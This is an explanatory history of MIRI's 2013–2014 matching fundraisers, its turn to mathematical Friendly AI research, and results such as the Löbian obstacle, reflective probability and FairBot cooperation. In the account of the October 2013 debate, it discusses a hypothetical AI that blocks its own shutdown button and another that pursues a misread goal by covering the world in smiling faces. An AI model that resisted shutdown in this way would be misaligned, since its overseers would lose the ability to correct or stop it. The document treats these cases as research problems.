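# MIRI's matching fundraisers of 2013 and 2014 and its turn to mathematics

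## MIRI in early 2013 and how its matching drives worked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. It was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. That spring it gave up most of its public outreach in favour of mathematical research. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, ran three fundraising drives between summer 2013 and summer 2014 to help pay for the new work. Each was a matching challenge, in which large donors promise to add a set sum for each dollar that others give before a deadline, up to a cap.

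### From three activities to one

The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000. By 2012 it published research on advanced AI, taught rationality (how to reason and decide well), and ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it had held since 2006, whose 2012 speakers included Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker and Peter Norvig. Muehlhauser told supporters in the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years, through the Summit, the discussion site LessWrong and other programs. He wrote that the community was now large enough to supply researchers, "if we can afford to hire them". MIRI (2025) later described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, before it turned to public warnings about AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2012 newsletter.

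The institute sold the Summit first. Singularity University, a teaching organisation co-founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had offered to buy it in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), and the deal closed a year later. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it was acquiring the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for researchers in Friendly AI, its name for technical work on making a self-improving AI keep humane goals. The sale therefore did little to cover daily running costs, and the institute still had to ask its donors for that money.

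The sale also required the institute to change its name, to avoid confusion with the buyer. MIRI said it chose a very general name after market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan". Rationality training passed to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which the institute had launched. CFAR ran five workshops in 2012, and by January 2013 it was a separate charity with its own funding, directed by Anna Salamon, a former research fellow of the institute.

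In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser traced the cut in outreach to mid-2012, when the institute entered negotiations over the Summit. He added that MIRI would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through. So the reasons MIRI published in the spring of 2013 partly explain a decision it had already half made, and it is unclear how far the shift was a change of mind.

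### Why mathematics

MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would put less effort into outreach and turn its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It made the decision after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. MIRI could not tell whether more outreach would achieve much, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had also taken up outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

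Muehlhauser's review at the end of the year supports the decision, though on thin evidence. He or his colleagues had given talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere, to audiences that he estimated from memory at 15 to 50 people. He could point to results only from the talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, after which MIRI received some donations. When he asked people who had begun to help MIRI how they first came across it, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by MIRI's research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky. So MIRI planned more of this "indirect" outreach and less direct outreach for 2014.

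MIRI had long written expository papers, which organized arguments that had circulated in conversation and on mailing lists. Visitors to its website read them, and staff sent them to dozens of contacts a month. But a survey article by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy and a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were on the way, and MIRI doubted that more exposition of the kind it could easily buy would add much to them.

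Strategy research, which asks how AI is likely to develop and what could usefully be done about it, was harder to expand with more money. Very few people had the necessary knowledge and analytic ability, and newcomers struggled to catch up because so little of the existing analysis was in writing. MIRI thought good strategy research was very valuable, and Carl Shulman, a staff member, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it.

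Academics could also engage with mathematics more easily than with AI strategy. A paper on AI strategy relies on disputed assumptions, for example that a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, and a reader who rejects one of them may see no reason to read on. A mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's worries. MIRI's example was the draft of a recent result. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and several other mathematicians commented on it within hours of its appearing. Their comments show that one draft drew attention, but not that mathematicians would join a research programme.

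Friendly AI had philosophical problems too, such as how to extrapolate human values, but MIRI thought these were still too confused to state precisely. Its standard example of a problem that could be stated precisely was the Löbian obstacle. Because of a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, an agent that reasons by formal proof has difficulty trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. MIRI hoped the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical, as the notion of information did with Claude Shannon's work in 1948. For 2013 it set them aside, as it did strategy research, because good work was hard to buy and academics were slow to take it up.

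MIRI planned to produce the mathematics cheaply, by holding several research workshops, probably with four to eight people each, at about $5,000 apiece. The model was a week-long pilot in November 2012, for which MIRI (2013) listed four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. The institute had held the pilot mostly to find out what size of team worked and whether the problem was tractable, and gave it only a small chance of a significant result. The four found a way to assign probabilities to logical statements that avoids some classical paradoxes of self-reference, and they judged it equivalent to one to three papers. This was encouraging, but the pilot lasted only a week and the participants assessed their own work. Herreshoff had also collaborated with the institute on and off since 2007, so the pilot was weak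 evidence of how strangers would do on the same problems.

MIRI seems to have recognized this. It presented the further workshops as experiments in how to produce this kind of research. It said it might hire mathematicians in 2013 but preferred to wait for more evidence. It also called itself "somewhat funding limited" on hiring.

### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, half a year into the new strategy, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met with three people who had doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, was on the list for MIRI's April workshop. Dario Amodei was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements the following January.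 The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is 62 pages long. MIRI edited and paraphrased it for clarity and privacy, so its wording only approximates what people said.

Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or to supply results for others, whether its technical problems were worth solving, and whether it was trying to attract the right people. Yudkowsky explained the strategy briefly, saying that MIRI should deal with the problem because civilisation was not doing so and he did not expect it to start. Muehlhauser had more reasons but was less sure of them. He expected some insights about strategy to come only from attempting the technical work, and he thought that technical problems drew cleverer people, whom he could then also interest in strategy.

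The participants spent much of the day debating whether safety requires anything like mathematical proof. Steinhardt argued that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that a statistical guarantee covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and that a machine leaves that distribution when it becomes superintelligent. He imagined an AI that makes people happy ten thousand times in a row because that is its only way to make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers the world in smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because a system with such a crude understanding of the world would have failed much earlier. Yudkowsky answered that the machine understands the world perfectly well, but the programmers have misread its goal. He argued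 that contact with reality corrects mistaken beliefs, whereas nothing outside the machine corrects a mistaken goal. He also denied that he was defending formal logic in its current state, which he thought was poorly suited to describing the environment. He wanted to prove properties of the machine's reasoning, especially the part that rewrites the machine.

Karnofsky's own doubt was about timing. He agreed that the problem was extremely hard and concluded that people should leave much of it until they had better AI tools: "the correct laboratory is the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky thought that development might go too fast for this, and that tools that were powerful enough to help and safe to use might be harder to build than Friendly AI.

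They also disagreed about who should do the work. Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was "too big for you and your team" and needed to become a field like string theory. He thought academics lacked only a readiness to choose problems by their importance, and that if MIRI could interest them some other way, good research would follow. Yudkowsky thought they lacked more than that. He said that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI did not then attack their own designs, as any computer security specialist would. Amodei pointed out that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a field whose importance was part of what they were arguing about. Karnofsky added that casual visitors to any new subject say foolish things until it gains some standing. Yudkowsky offered no theory in reply, and said he was reporting what he saw and assumed it would continue. I think Karnofsky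 and Amodei had the stronger argument, if only because nobody would be working seriously on a neglected subject whether or not academics had the ability.

Muehlhauser was puzzled by the criticism that MIRI neglected academia, since he saw engaging with it as much of his job. The remaining disagreement was partly about which academics to engage. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt and the people he knew, who worked on AI, and Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the task. Muehlhauser also warned that knowledge of how to build a Friendly AI could help somebody build an unsafe one, which might limit how much of the work MIRI could do in public.

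For a donor, the most revealing exchange was about the Löbian obstacle. Steinhardt had supposed that MIRI worked on it because any safe AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said he kept meeting this misunderstanding. He thought the obstacle might never arise in a future theory of AI, but it was crisp enough for other people to work on and so gave them a way into the study of machines that reason about themselves. This fits the April strategy of favouring problems that mathematicians could pick up. It also means that progress on the obstacle was at best indirect evidence of progress towards safe AI. Steinhardt was much more excited by the problem of how an AI could acquire goals that nobody has written down for it.

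Amodei thought that MIRI could get more people working on its problems by describing them in plain English, explaining why they mattered, and leaving academics to formalise them. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve half or more of a problem before he could hand it over. The two sides then tried an example, an AI that does not resist somebody pressing its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input at regular intervals and halts when the input reads one. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because an AI whose goal was to stack red blocks would still put its hand in front of the button. After several more attempts in plain English, with Yudkowsky there to correct each misreading, Steinhardt said that he understood the problem but did not think it was the right one to work on yet, because it depended on other problems that had to come first.

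Nobody changed sides that day. Late in the conversation, Karnofsky remarked that they had not yet discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was good. Steinhardt returned to the question of presentation in January 2014. In notes MIRI (2014) published, he advised starting from badly engineered systems and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited by the framing.

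### How a match worked

Suppose the matching donors have promised up to $115,000, and a supporter gives $100 while the drive is open. The matching donors add $100, so MIRI receives $200. Once supporters' gifts total $115,000, the match is used up, and a further $100 brings MIRI only $100. If the gifts stop at $80,000, the matching donors owe $80,000 and may keep the remaining $35,000. How much a match adds depends on whether they would in fact keep it.

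In the comments on the summer 2013 drive, MIRI (2013) offered to count six months of a monthly donor's gifts at once if the donor pledged to keep giving for that long. Someone who pledged $50 a month thus added $300 to the total on the day of the pledge, and drew $300 from the matching donors. The announcement for the following winter's drive gave the example of $834 a month counting as a $5,000 gift, and MIRI (2014) kept the rule in summer 2014. One reader who took up the offer in 2013 had already been giving monthly for about two years. The totals of these drives therefore include some money that MIRI had not yet received and some that donors would probably have given anyway.

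The winter 2012 drive is the natural baseline for the later ones. It opened on 6 December, the day of the announcement about the Summit. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) named eight matching donors, who together put up $115,000. One of them was Bárász, who had just attended the November workshop. The original deadline was 5 January 2013. By 9 January, MIRI had moved it to 20 January and the total was $93,000, so without the extension the drive would have fallen at least $22,000 short of its cap. The drive eventually reached the cap, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reported $230,000 over 45 days, half from the matching donors and half from everyone else.

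That sum would have paid for 46 workshops at the price in the April plan. MIRI needed donations to pay salaries if it was to hire the mathematicians it hoped to find. The drive is an imperfect measure of what supporters gave before the turn to mathematics, because MIRI had already promised in the appeal that a much larger share of the money would go to research, and had listed recruiting "top-level math talent" for a Friendly AI team among its aims.

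## Summer 2013: a $200,000 match and the first mathematical results

MIRI's first drive under the new strategy opened on 8 July 2013. Four donors offered to match every gift one for one until 15 August, up to $200,000. MIRI's *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013) named them as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev. The cap was almost 75% higher than the previous winter's, and supporters had 39 days to reach it, six fewer than the winter drive had taken.

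Donors reached the $200,000 goal on the last evening. At 8:45 p.m. Pacific time MIRI wrote on its Facebook page that it needed another $555, and eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount. The fundraiser brought in $400,000 including the match, and MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) called it the largest in the organization's history.

The LessWrong copy of the announcement has a completion note dated 15 September, a month after the deadline. The drive must have ended earlier, because MIRI reported the result on its blog on 21 August. The September date may be a mistake for 15 August, or the day someone updated the post.

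### How far MIRI had moved to research

MIRI told donors that early in the year it had "made a transition from movement-building to research", and listed six new papers, four of them technical. Three of the technical papers, on the definability of truth, "tiling" agents and cooperation between programs, contain the results explained below. In the fourth, Alex Altair of MIRI compared methods of making decisions when somebody has already predicted the choice. MIRI's researchers had described that problem before in LessWrong posts and a 117-page report, and Altair's version was shorter and more formal.

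The other two papers fit the claim less well. Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" concerns how quickly an AI could improve itself. He made it the first in a series on open problems in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser counted it as strategy research, which MIRI had set aside for the year. The sixth paper was Sotala and Yampolskiy's 60-page survey of proposed responses to the risks of advanced AI, which MIRI had been expecting in April. MIRI (2013) published the survey itself because it was too long for a journal.

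So MIRI could fairly say that it now put mathematics first, but the list is weaker evidence of what the new strategy could produce, because much of the work predated the strategy. The core of the truth paper came from the pilot workshop of November 2012. According to MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on the problem behind the tiling paper as early as the summer of 2009. Only the paper on cooperation grew out of a workshop held after the change, and someone outside MIRI had already proved its central theorem.

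MIRI still wrote for general readers. Its list of accomplishments included an ebook, a decision theory FAQ and six analyses on its blog, and it planned two more ebooks. But it had parted with its full-time executive assistant because technical research required less of that support. Muehlhauser (2013) told newsletter readers in the spring that MIRI had "finally" become the research institute it had wanted to be for about a decade. About 50 people celebrated the "relaunch" at a party in San Francisco on 11 April, where Qiaochu Yuan of UC Berkeley explained the Löbian obstacle.

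### The April workshop

Yuan was in the middle of MIRI's second research workshop at the time. It lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, Yudkowsky and 11 visitors from North America and Europe, though only five of the 12 could stay throughout. It was much larger than the workshops MIRI had planned. MIRI wanted to try as many open problems with as many people as possible, to find out quickly which problems they could make progress on and which researchers were likely to contribute later.

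MIRI judged that three lines of work had made the most progress: Christiano's approach to truth, a framework for cooperation developed by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, and a way round the Löbian obstacle proposed by Benja Fallenstein, who worked on mathematical models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University. MIRI took this as a reason to hold more workshops, but with fewer people and narrower subjects.

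### A language that describes its own probabilities

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If a language had a predicate "True" that applied to exactly its true sentences, one could construct a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true". G would then be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction.

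Logicians have usually responded by discussing whether a language's sentences are true only in a richer language, or by allowing sentences like G to be neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found the second response unsatisfying. In the passage that MIRI printed in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they pointed out that such a language has no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many properties of interest become undefined along with the paradoxes.

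Their alternative was to replace truth with probability. The language gets a symbol P for the probability that the system assigns to each of its own sentences, and P has to satisfy a reflection principle. For any sentence φ and any numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does.

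Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrated this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if a system assigns it 29%, but false if the system assigns it 30%. If the system had exact access to its own probability, it would have to move to certainty one way or the other, and would then be wrong. Under the new scheme, the system assigns 30% but remains very slightly uncertain of that figure. It assigns about a 30% chance to the figure being slightly below 0.3 and about a 70% chance to its being slightly above. It is still certain that the figure is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and the same holds for any narrower margin, but it can never state the figure exactly. A co-author of the paper, answering readers on LessWrong, thought this a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where he never relied on exact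 comparisons of decimal numbers.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody had a computable version and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

Readers also found other problems. One noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial because its statement referred to the wrong language, although the proof established the stronger claim the authors intended. Another described an agent choosing between a certain payoff of 5 and a bet that pays 10 with 90% probability. The bet is worth 9 on average, but the reader found an assignment of probabilities, apparently allowed by the theory, under which the agent takes the 5. The agent is sure that it will not take the bet, and the reflection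 principle does too little to restrict what it may believe would happen if it did. Another reader had met similar difficulties and thought that using the theory for decisions would require new ideas.

The later post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* showed that the limits went deeper. It proves that a system of this kind can satisfy the reflection principle but must give probability zero to the claim that its own probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle. Researchers made more progress on computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. All five authors worked at MIRI.

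### The Löbian obstacle

The second result concerns an AI that builds a successor or rewrites its own code. Suppose the AI acts only after proving that the action is safe. Its successor will do the same, in situations the first AI cannot foresee. To approve the successor, the first AI therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same formal system, the first AI must prove within that system that the system's own proofs can be relied on.

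Löb's theorem rules this out. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement that S proves φ. The theorem is that if S proves □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true"), then S proves φ itself.

The argument uses a sentence L constructed to mean "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose L has a proof. S can verify that proof, so S also proves that L has one. Combining L with the statement that L has a proof gives a proof of φ, and by assumption φ is true if it has a proof. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if L has a proof, then φ". That sentence is L, so L has a proof, and φ follows.

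Suppose that S proves its own soundness, meaning that it proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every φ, including "0 = 1", which makes it worthless. A consistent system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. An AI that followed the obvious design would therefore have to give its successor a weaker system than its own, and after enough generations the successors' systems could prove very little.

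Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote about 20,000 words on the problem, for readers who know a good deal of mathematics, in a draft that MIRI announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the abstract in the July newsletter from Muehlhauser (2013), they showed that technical methods could avoid the obstacle but only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They extended their formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. For uncertain environments they had only what they called a "very crude" extension, and they left open which decision rule a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should use. This was a large gap, since any real AI would be uncertain about its surroundings.

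The problem remains open. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that the obstacle may affect only agents that rely on proof. Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents tile. Demski and colleagues offer some first theorems to that effect, which they describe as sketches. In one of them, the agent trusts its later self only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They think such theorems are still far from yielding practical advice.

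### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting no matter what the other chooses. The usual conclusion is that rational players who meet only once will both defect.

The April group studied a version in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Nobody can exploit such a program, but its cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy, which makes the two defect against each other. Programs could also simulate their opponents,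 but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead used a program they named FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection at first seem equally possible. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

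1. From the first program's code, if B has a proof, then A is true. From the second program's code, if A has a proof, then B is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and B has a proof, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. This is exactly the condition in Löb's theorem, so "A and B" has a proof.
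5. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

The same reasoning does not lead to defection, because a FairBot acts on finding a proof of cooperation, and a proof of defection would trigger nothing. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and, in many cases, can use different formal systems. As long as arithmetic is sound, no opponent can get a FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft, and the paper reproduces his proof with his permission.

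Their own additions included a second program, PrudentBot, designed to fix a weakness in FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, though it gains nothing by doing so. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. To readers who thought this unkind, they pointed out that a cold virus could count as an unconditional cooperator because it refrains from mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

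The authors could not find a useful sense in which PrudentBot, or any other program of this type, is the best. For any program, one can invent an opponent that punishes it for some arbitrary feature of its code. They also left open what happens with more than two players, in games where players must bargain, and when programs reason with probabilities. To the question of whether intelligent agents would now cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, they answered, "In a word, no, not yet." Real agents cannot count on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the search for proofs could take impossibly long. Critch's paper addressed part of this problem with a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

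Of the three results, this one seems to have spread furthest. A version appeared at a workshop of AAAI-14, a large academic conference on AI, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still works through the FairBot proof in an appendix. The result is also the easiest of the three to appreciate without caring about Friendly AI, and MIRI had hoped for work like that when it chose mathematics.

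### The donors on LessWrong

MIRI announced the drive on LessWrong on 23 July, two weeks after it opened. When a reader asked whether the delay was deliberate or an oversight, Muehlhauser said that MIRI had partly wanted to learn whether donors followed its blog, its newsletter or LessWrong. He had also been waiting for an interview in which Fallenstein would explain what happened at the workshops, but the interview was taking too long. MIRI published it as *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) on 4 August, with less than two weeks of the drive left.

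The delay was not a very clean experiment. One reader had learned of the drive from the blog but gave only after reading the comments on LessWrong, so a count by date or by channel would have misclassified that gift. The comments did persuade some people to give. A student who gave $10, and admitted to having been nervous about giving more, prompted another student to make a first donation. But the gifts reported in the thread were small in total. At one point a reader added up the medium and large ones and got roughly $11,000, about a twentieth of what supporters had to raise.

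The longest argument was about when to donate. After one donor mentioned giving $1,000 a month despite a pay cut, another reader advised borrowing the money, donating it all at once to get the match, and repaying the loan monthly. Others called going into debt for a charity reckless, and one asked whether selling a kidney came next. When the reader who had suggested the loan learned that there was a match about every six months, he or she proposed that monthly donors save their money for the next one. Somebody recalled that MIRI preferred monthly gifts because it could plan around them. The reader then asked why the large donors rewarded people for giving twice a year. The only answer was a guess that matching raised more from people who did not give monthly.

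MIRI's offer to count six months of pledged gifts at once removed most of the reason to save donations for a drive. Nobody in the thread answered the more important question of whether the drives usually reached their caps. If a drive is going to fill anyway, a gift moved into it attracts no extra matching money. This one filled only hours before the deadline, so a donor who had held back $1,000 for the winter could have cost MIRI another $1,000 in matching money in August, provided the large donors would really have kept any unused matching funds.

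One reader objected that an AI must first be given humane values and then keep them, and that nearly all of MIRI's current work was on the second task. The reader could name only a few early proposals for the first, including Yudkowsky's nine-year-old idea of having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If nobody could specify humane values, a method of preserving an AI's values would not help, and the only remaining option might be to prevent advanced AI through global regulation. The objection is serious for the tiling work in particular, because a guarantee that an AI's goals will never change does not help if the goals are wrong. But it does not make the work pointless, because well-chosen values would be of little use if the AI lost them when it rewrote itself.

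The reader also asked whether MIRI planned to work on the problem of values. MIRI replied that it did, and that the next open problem Yudkowsky meant to write up was about values. The next one MIRI published, in December, was about how a reasoning program can treat itself as part of the physical world.

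## Winter 2013: Peter Thiel's threefold match for new large donors

MIRI announced its next fundraiser on its blog on 2 December 2013. Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal, offered the whole match. Until 15 January 2014, he would add one dollar for every dollar supporters gave, and three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor", someone who had given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. Thiel would pay up to $250,000, a quarter more than the matching donors had offered in the summer.

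MIRI counted employers' matching gifts toward the $5,000 threshold, so some donors needed to give only $2,500 themselves, or $417 a month for six months. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that $2,500 could then become $20,000, since the employer would add $2,500 and Thiel $15,000. MIRI also accepted Bitcoin and XRP, the currency of the Ripple payment network, at their market value on the day of the gift.

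If a first-time donor gave $4,999, Thiel added $4,999 and MIRI received $9,998. If the donor gave $5,000 instead, Thiel added $15,000 and MIRI received $20,000. MIRI told readers that it might never be able to repeat the offer and did not expect to reach the cap "without substantial use of 3:1 matching".

### What the drive raised

MIRI reached the cap three weeks before the deadline, so the drive lasted about three weeks, compared with 39 days for the summer drive. The final gift came from Patrick LaVictoire, the mathematician who had worked on cooperation between programs at the April workshop. In MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!*, Muehlhauser wrote that he had not expected to finish so quickly. He attributed the speed to the threefold match, which had brought in ten new large donors, an unusually high number.

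Muehlhauser gave no total in the notice, but the terms of the match set limits to it. Suppose that ordinary donors gave x dollars and new large donors gave y, counting employers' contributions. Thiel's money ran out when

x + 3y = 250,000.

At that point MIRI had x + y from its supporters and $250,000 from Thiel. Since x = 250,000 − 3y, the total was

(250,000 − 3y) + y + 250,000 = 500,000 − 2y.

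Without any new large donors, the drive would have raised $500,000 by the time it reached its cap. If new large donors had given all the money, their gifts would have come to about $83,000 and the total to about $333,000. The ten new large donors gave at least $5,000 each, or at least $50,000 together. So if Thiel matched all ten in full, the drive had raised at most $400,000 when it reached its cap, the amount the summer drive raised with a smaller match.

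Each dollar from a new large donor used up three dollars of Thiel's money, so the more these donors gave, the less MIRI had to raise to reach the cap. In the summer, supporters had to give $200,000 to use up a $200,000 match, but in the winter $150,000 or less was enough to use up $250,000. The drive would therefore have finished sooner even if the threefold rate had not persuaded anyone to give more. For example, $100,000 from ordinary donors and $50,000 from new large donors would have used up the full $250,000, whereas a one-for-one match would have left $100,000 of it unclaimed. The number of new large donors is better evidence for Muehlhauser's explanation than the early finish.

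It is also unclear how much of the $250,000, if any, depended on other donors. In MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014), Thiel instead pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 if other donors matched it, which they did. He gave $250,000 again, but less than half of it was conditional. Perhaps this was the amount he was willing to give MIRI in a year, but that does not establish that he would have paid it in 2013 if the drive had failed.

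### Whether the threefold rate brought in the large donors

Research on match ratios gives some reason to doubt Muehlhauser's explanation. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List 2007) reports an August 2005 experiment on 50,083 past donors to a liberal American civil liberties organisation. A random third received an ordinary fundraising letter. The others received the same letter with an offer from a fellow member to match their gifts at one of three rates.

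| Offer | Recipients who gave | Average gift per letter sent, without the match |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| $1 for each $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| $2 for each $1 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| $3 for each $1 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Offering a match raised the average by 19%, but the higher rates brought no significant further gain. Later field studies mostly found the same. *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions* (Epperson and Reif, 2019) reviewed the experiments and found that rates above one for one had no overall benefit in the field, counting only what donors themselves give. For example, customers of a German bus company paid to offset their carbon emissions more often when the company matched their payments one for one, but a threefold match did not increase this further.

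These experiments differ from Thiel's offer in both their donors and their match rates. Karlan and List left out anyone who had previously given the organisation more than $1,000, and the people who responded gave about $44 on average. Each person was offered a single rate for a gift of any size, whereas MIRI's donors were offered two rates and could get the higher one only by giving $5,000. Someone considering a $2,000 gift to MIRI therefore had a strong reason to give more than twice as much, which they would not have had if every gift were matched threefold.

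Studies of matches with a threshold are closer to Thiel's match. Adena and Huck's *Personalized fundraising* (2022) tested adding a fixed sum to gifts above a certain size and found that the best threshold was about 75% above the donor's previous gift. By that rule, $5,000 suited someone who had previously given around $2,900. It was far too high for most supporters, and it could not raise the gift of anyone who already meant to give $5,000. Epperson and Reif describe an experiment in which a match for gifts of at least €50 did about as well as a match for all gifts, mainly because most donors gave more than €50 anyway.

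The largest synthesis of the evidence, *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), doesn't settle the question. It combined 137 estimates from 26 papers on matches and on rebates, which refund part of a gift. It found that charities receive much more, including the matching money, when a match makes giving cheaper. But it excluded matches with thresholds, and it found signs that the published studies exaggerate how strongly donors respond.

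Other features of the offer may have mattered as much as the rate. Gee and Schreck (2017), in *Do Beliefs about Peers Matter for Donation Matching?*, suggested that matches sometimes fail because people expect others to use up the matching funds whether or not they give. MIRI's warning that it would probably miss the cap without large gifts gave potential large donors a reason to think their gift was needed. Thiel's name may also have helped. In research with the charity TechnoServe, which had a matching grant from the Gates Foundation, Karlan and List argued that a match can signal a charity's quality. There is also some evidence that a bonus attracts new donors in particular. Helms-McCarty, Diette and Holloway (2016) found that a promise to add $10 to each gift helped a charity attract them.

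The rise in cryptocurrency prices is another possible explanation. MIRI noted in the announcement that Bitcoin and XRP had both "recently jumped in value", so some supporters were richer and could reach $5,000 with coins that had been worth much less a few months before. MIRI did not say how many of the ten gave this way. Because the price rise and the threefold match came at the same time, and there was no comparison group, nobody can separate their effects.

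Donors would probably have given some of this money without the threefold match. On LessWrong, MIRI confirmed that a gift of $5,000 qualified after the donor explained that he had "borrowed" it from what he expected to give in future. If he would otherwise have given $1,000 a year for five years, matched one-for-one, MIRI would have received $10,000 over that time. Instead it received $20,000 at once. The extra $10,000 came from Thiel, and MIRI could expect less from this donor later. Another reader, who gave $10,000, called the offer well timed because he or she had just found work in Silicon Valley as part of a plan to earn money for MIRI. That donor would probably have given something anyway.

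Two days after the drive opened, Carl Shulman, whom MIRI had assigned to strategy research, commented on GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*. He wrote that matching funds meant to attract new donors should not go to committed ones, and that Thiel's terms addressed this directly. But he also saw a risk that if donors came to expect such offers, some might hold back their gifts until they could make one large enough to qualify. He thought the details were worth testing.

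The offer probably persuaded several people to give $5,000 when they would have given less or waited. That threshold is a more likely cause than the threefold rate alone. MIRI gained less from the offer over several years than it did that winter.

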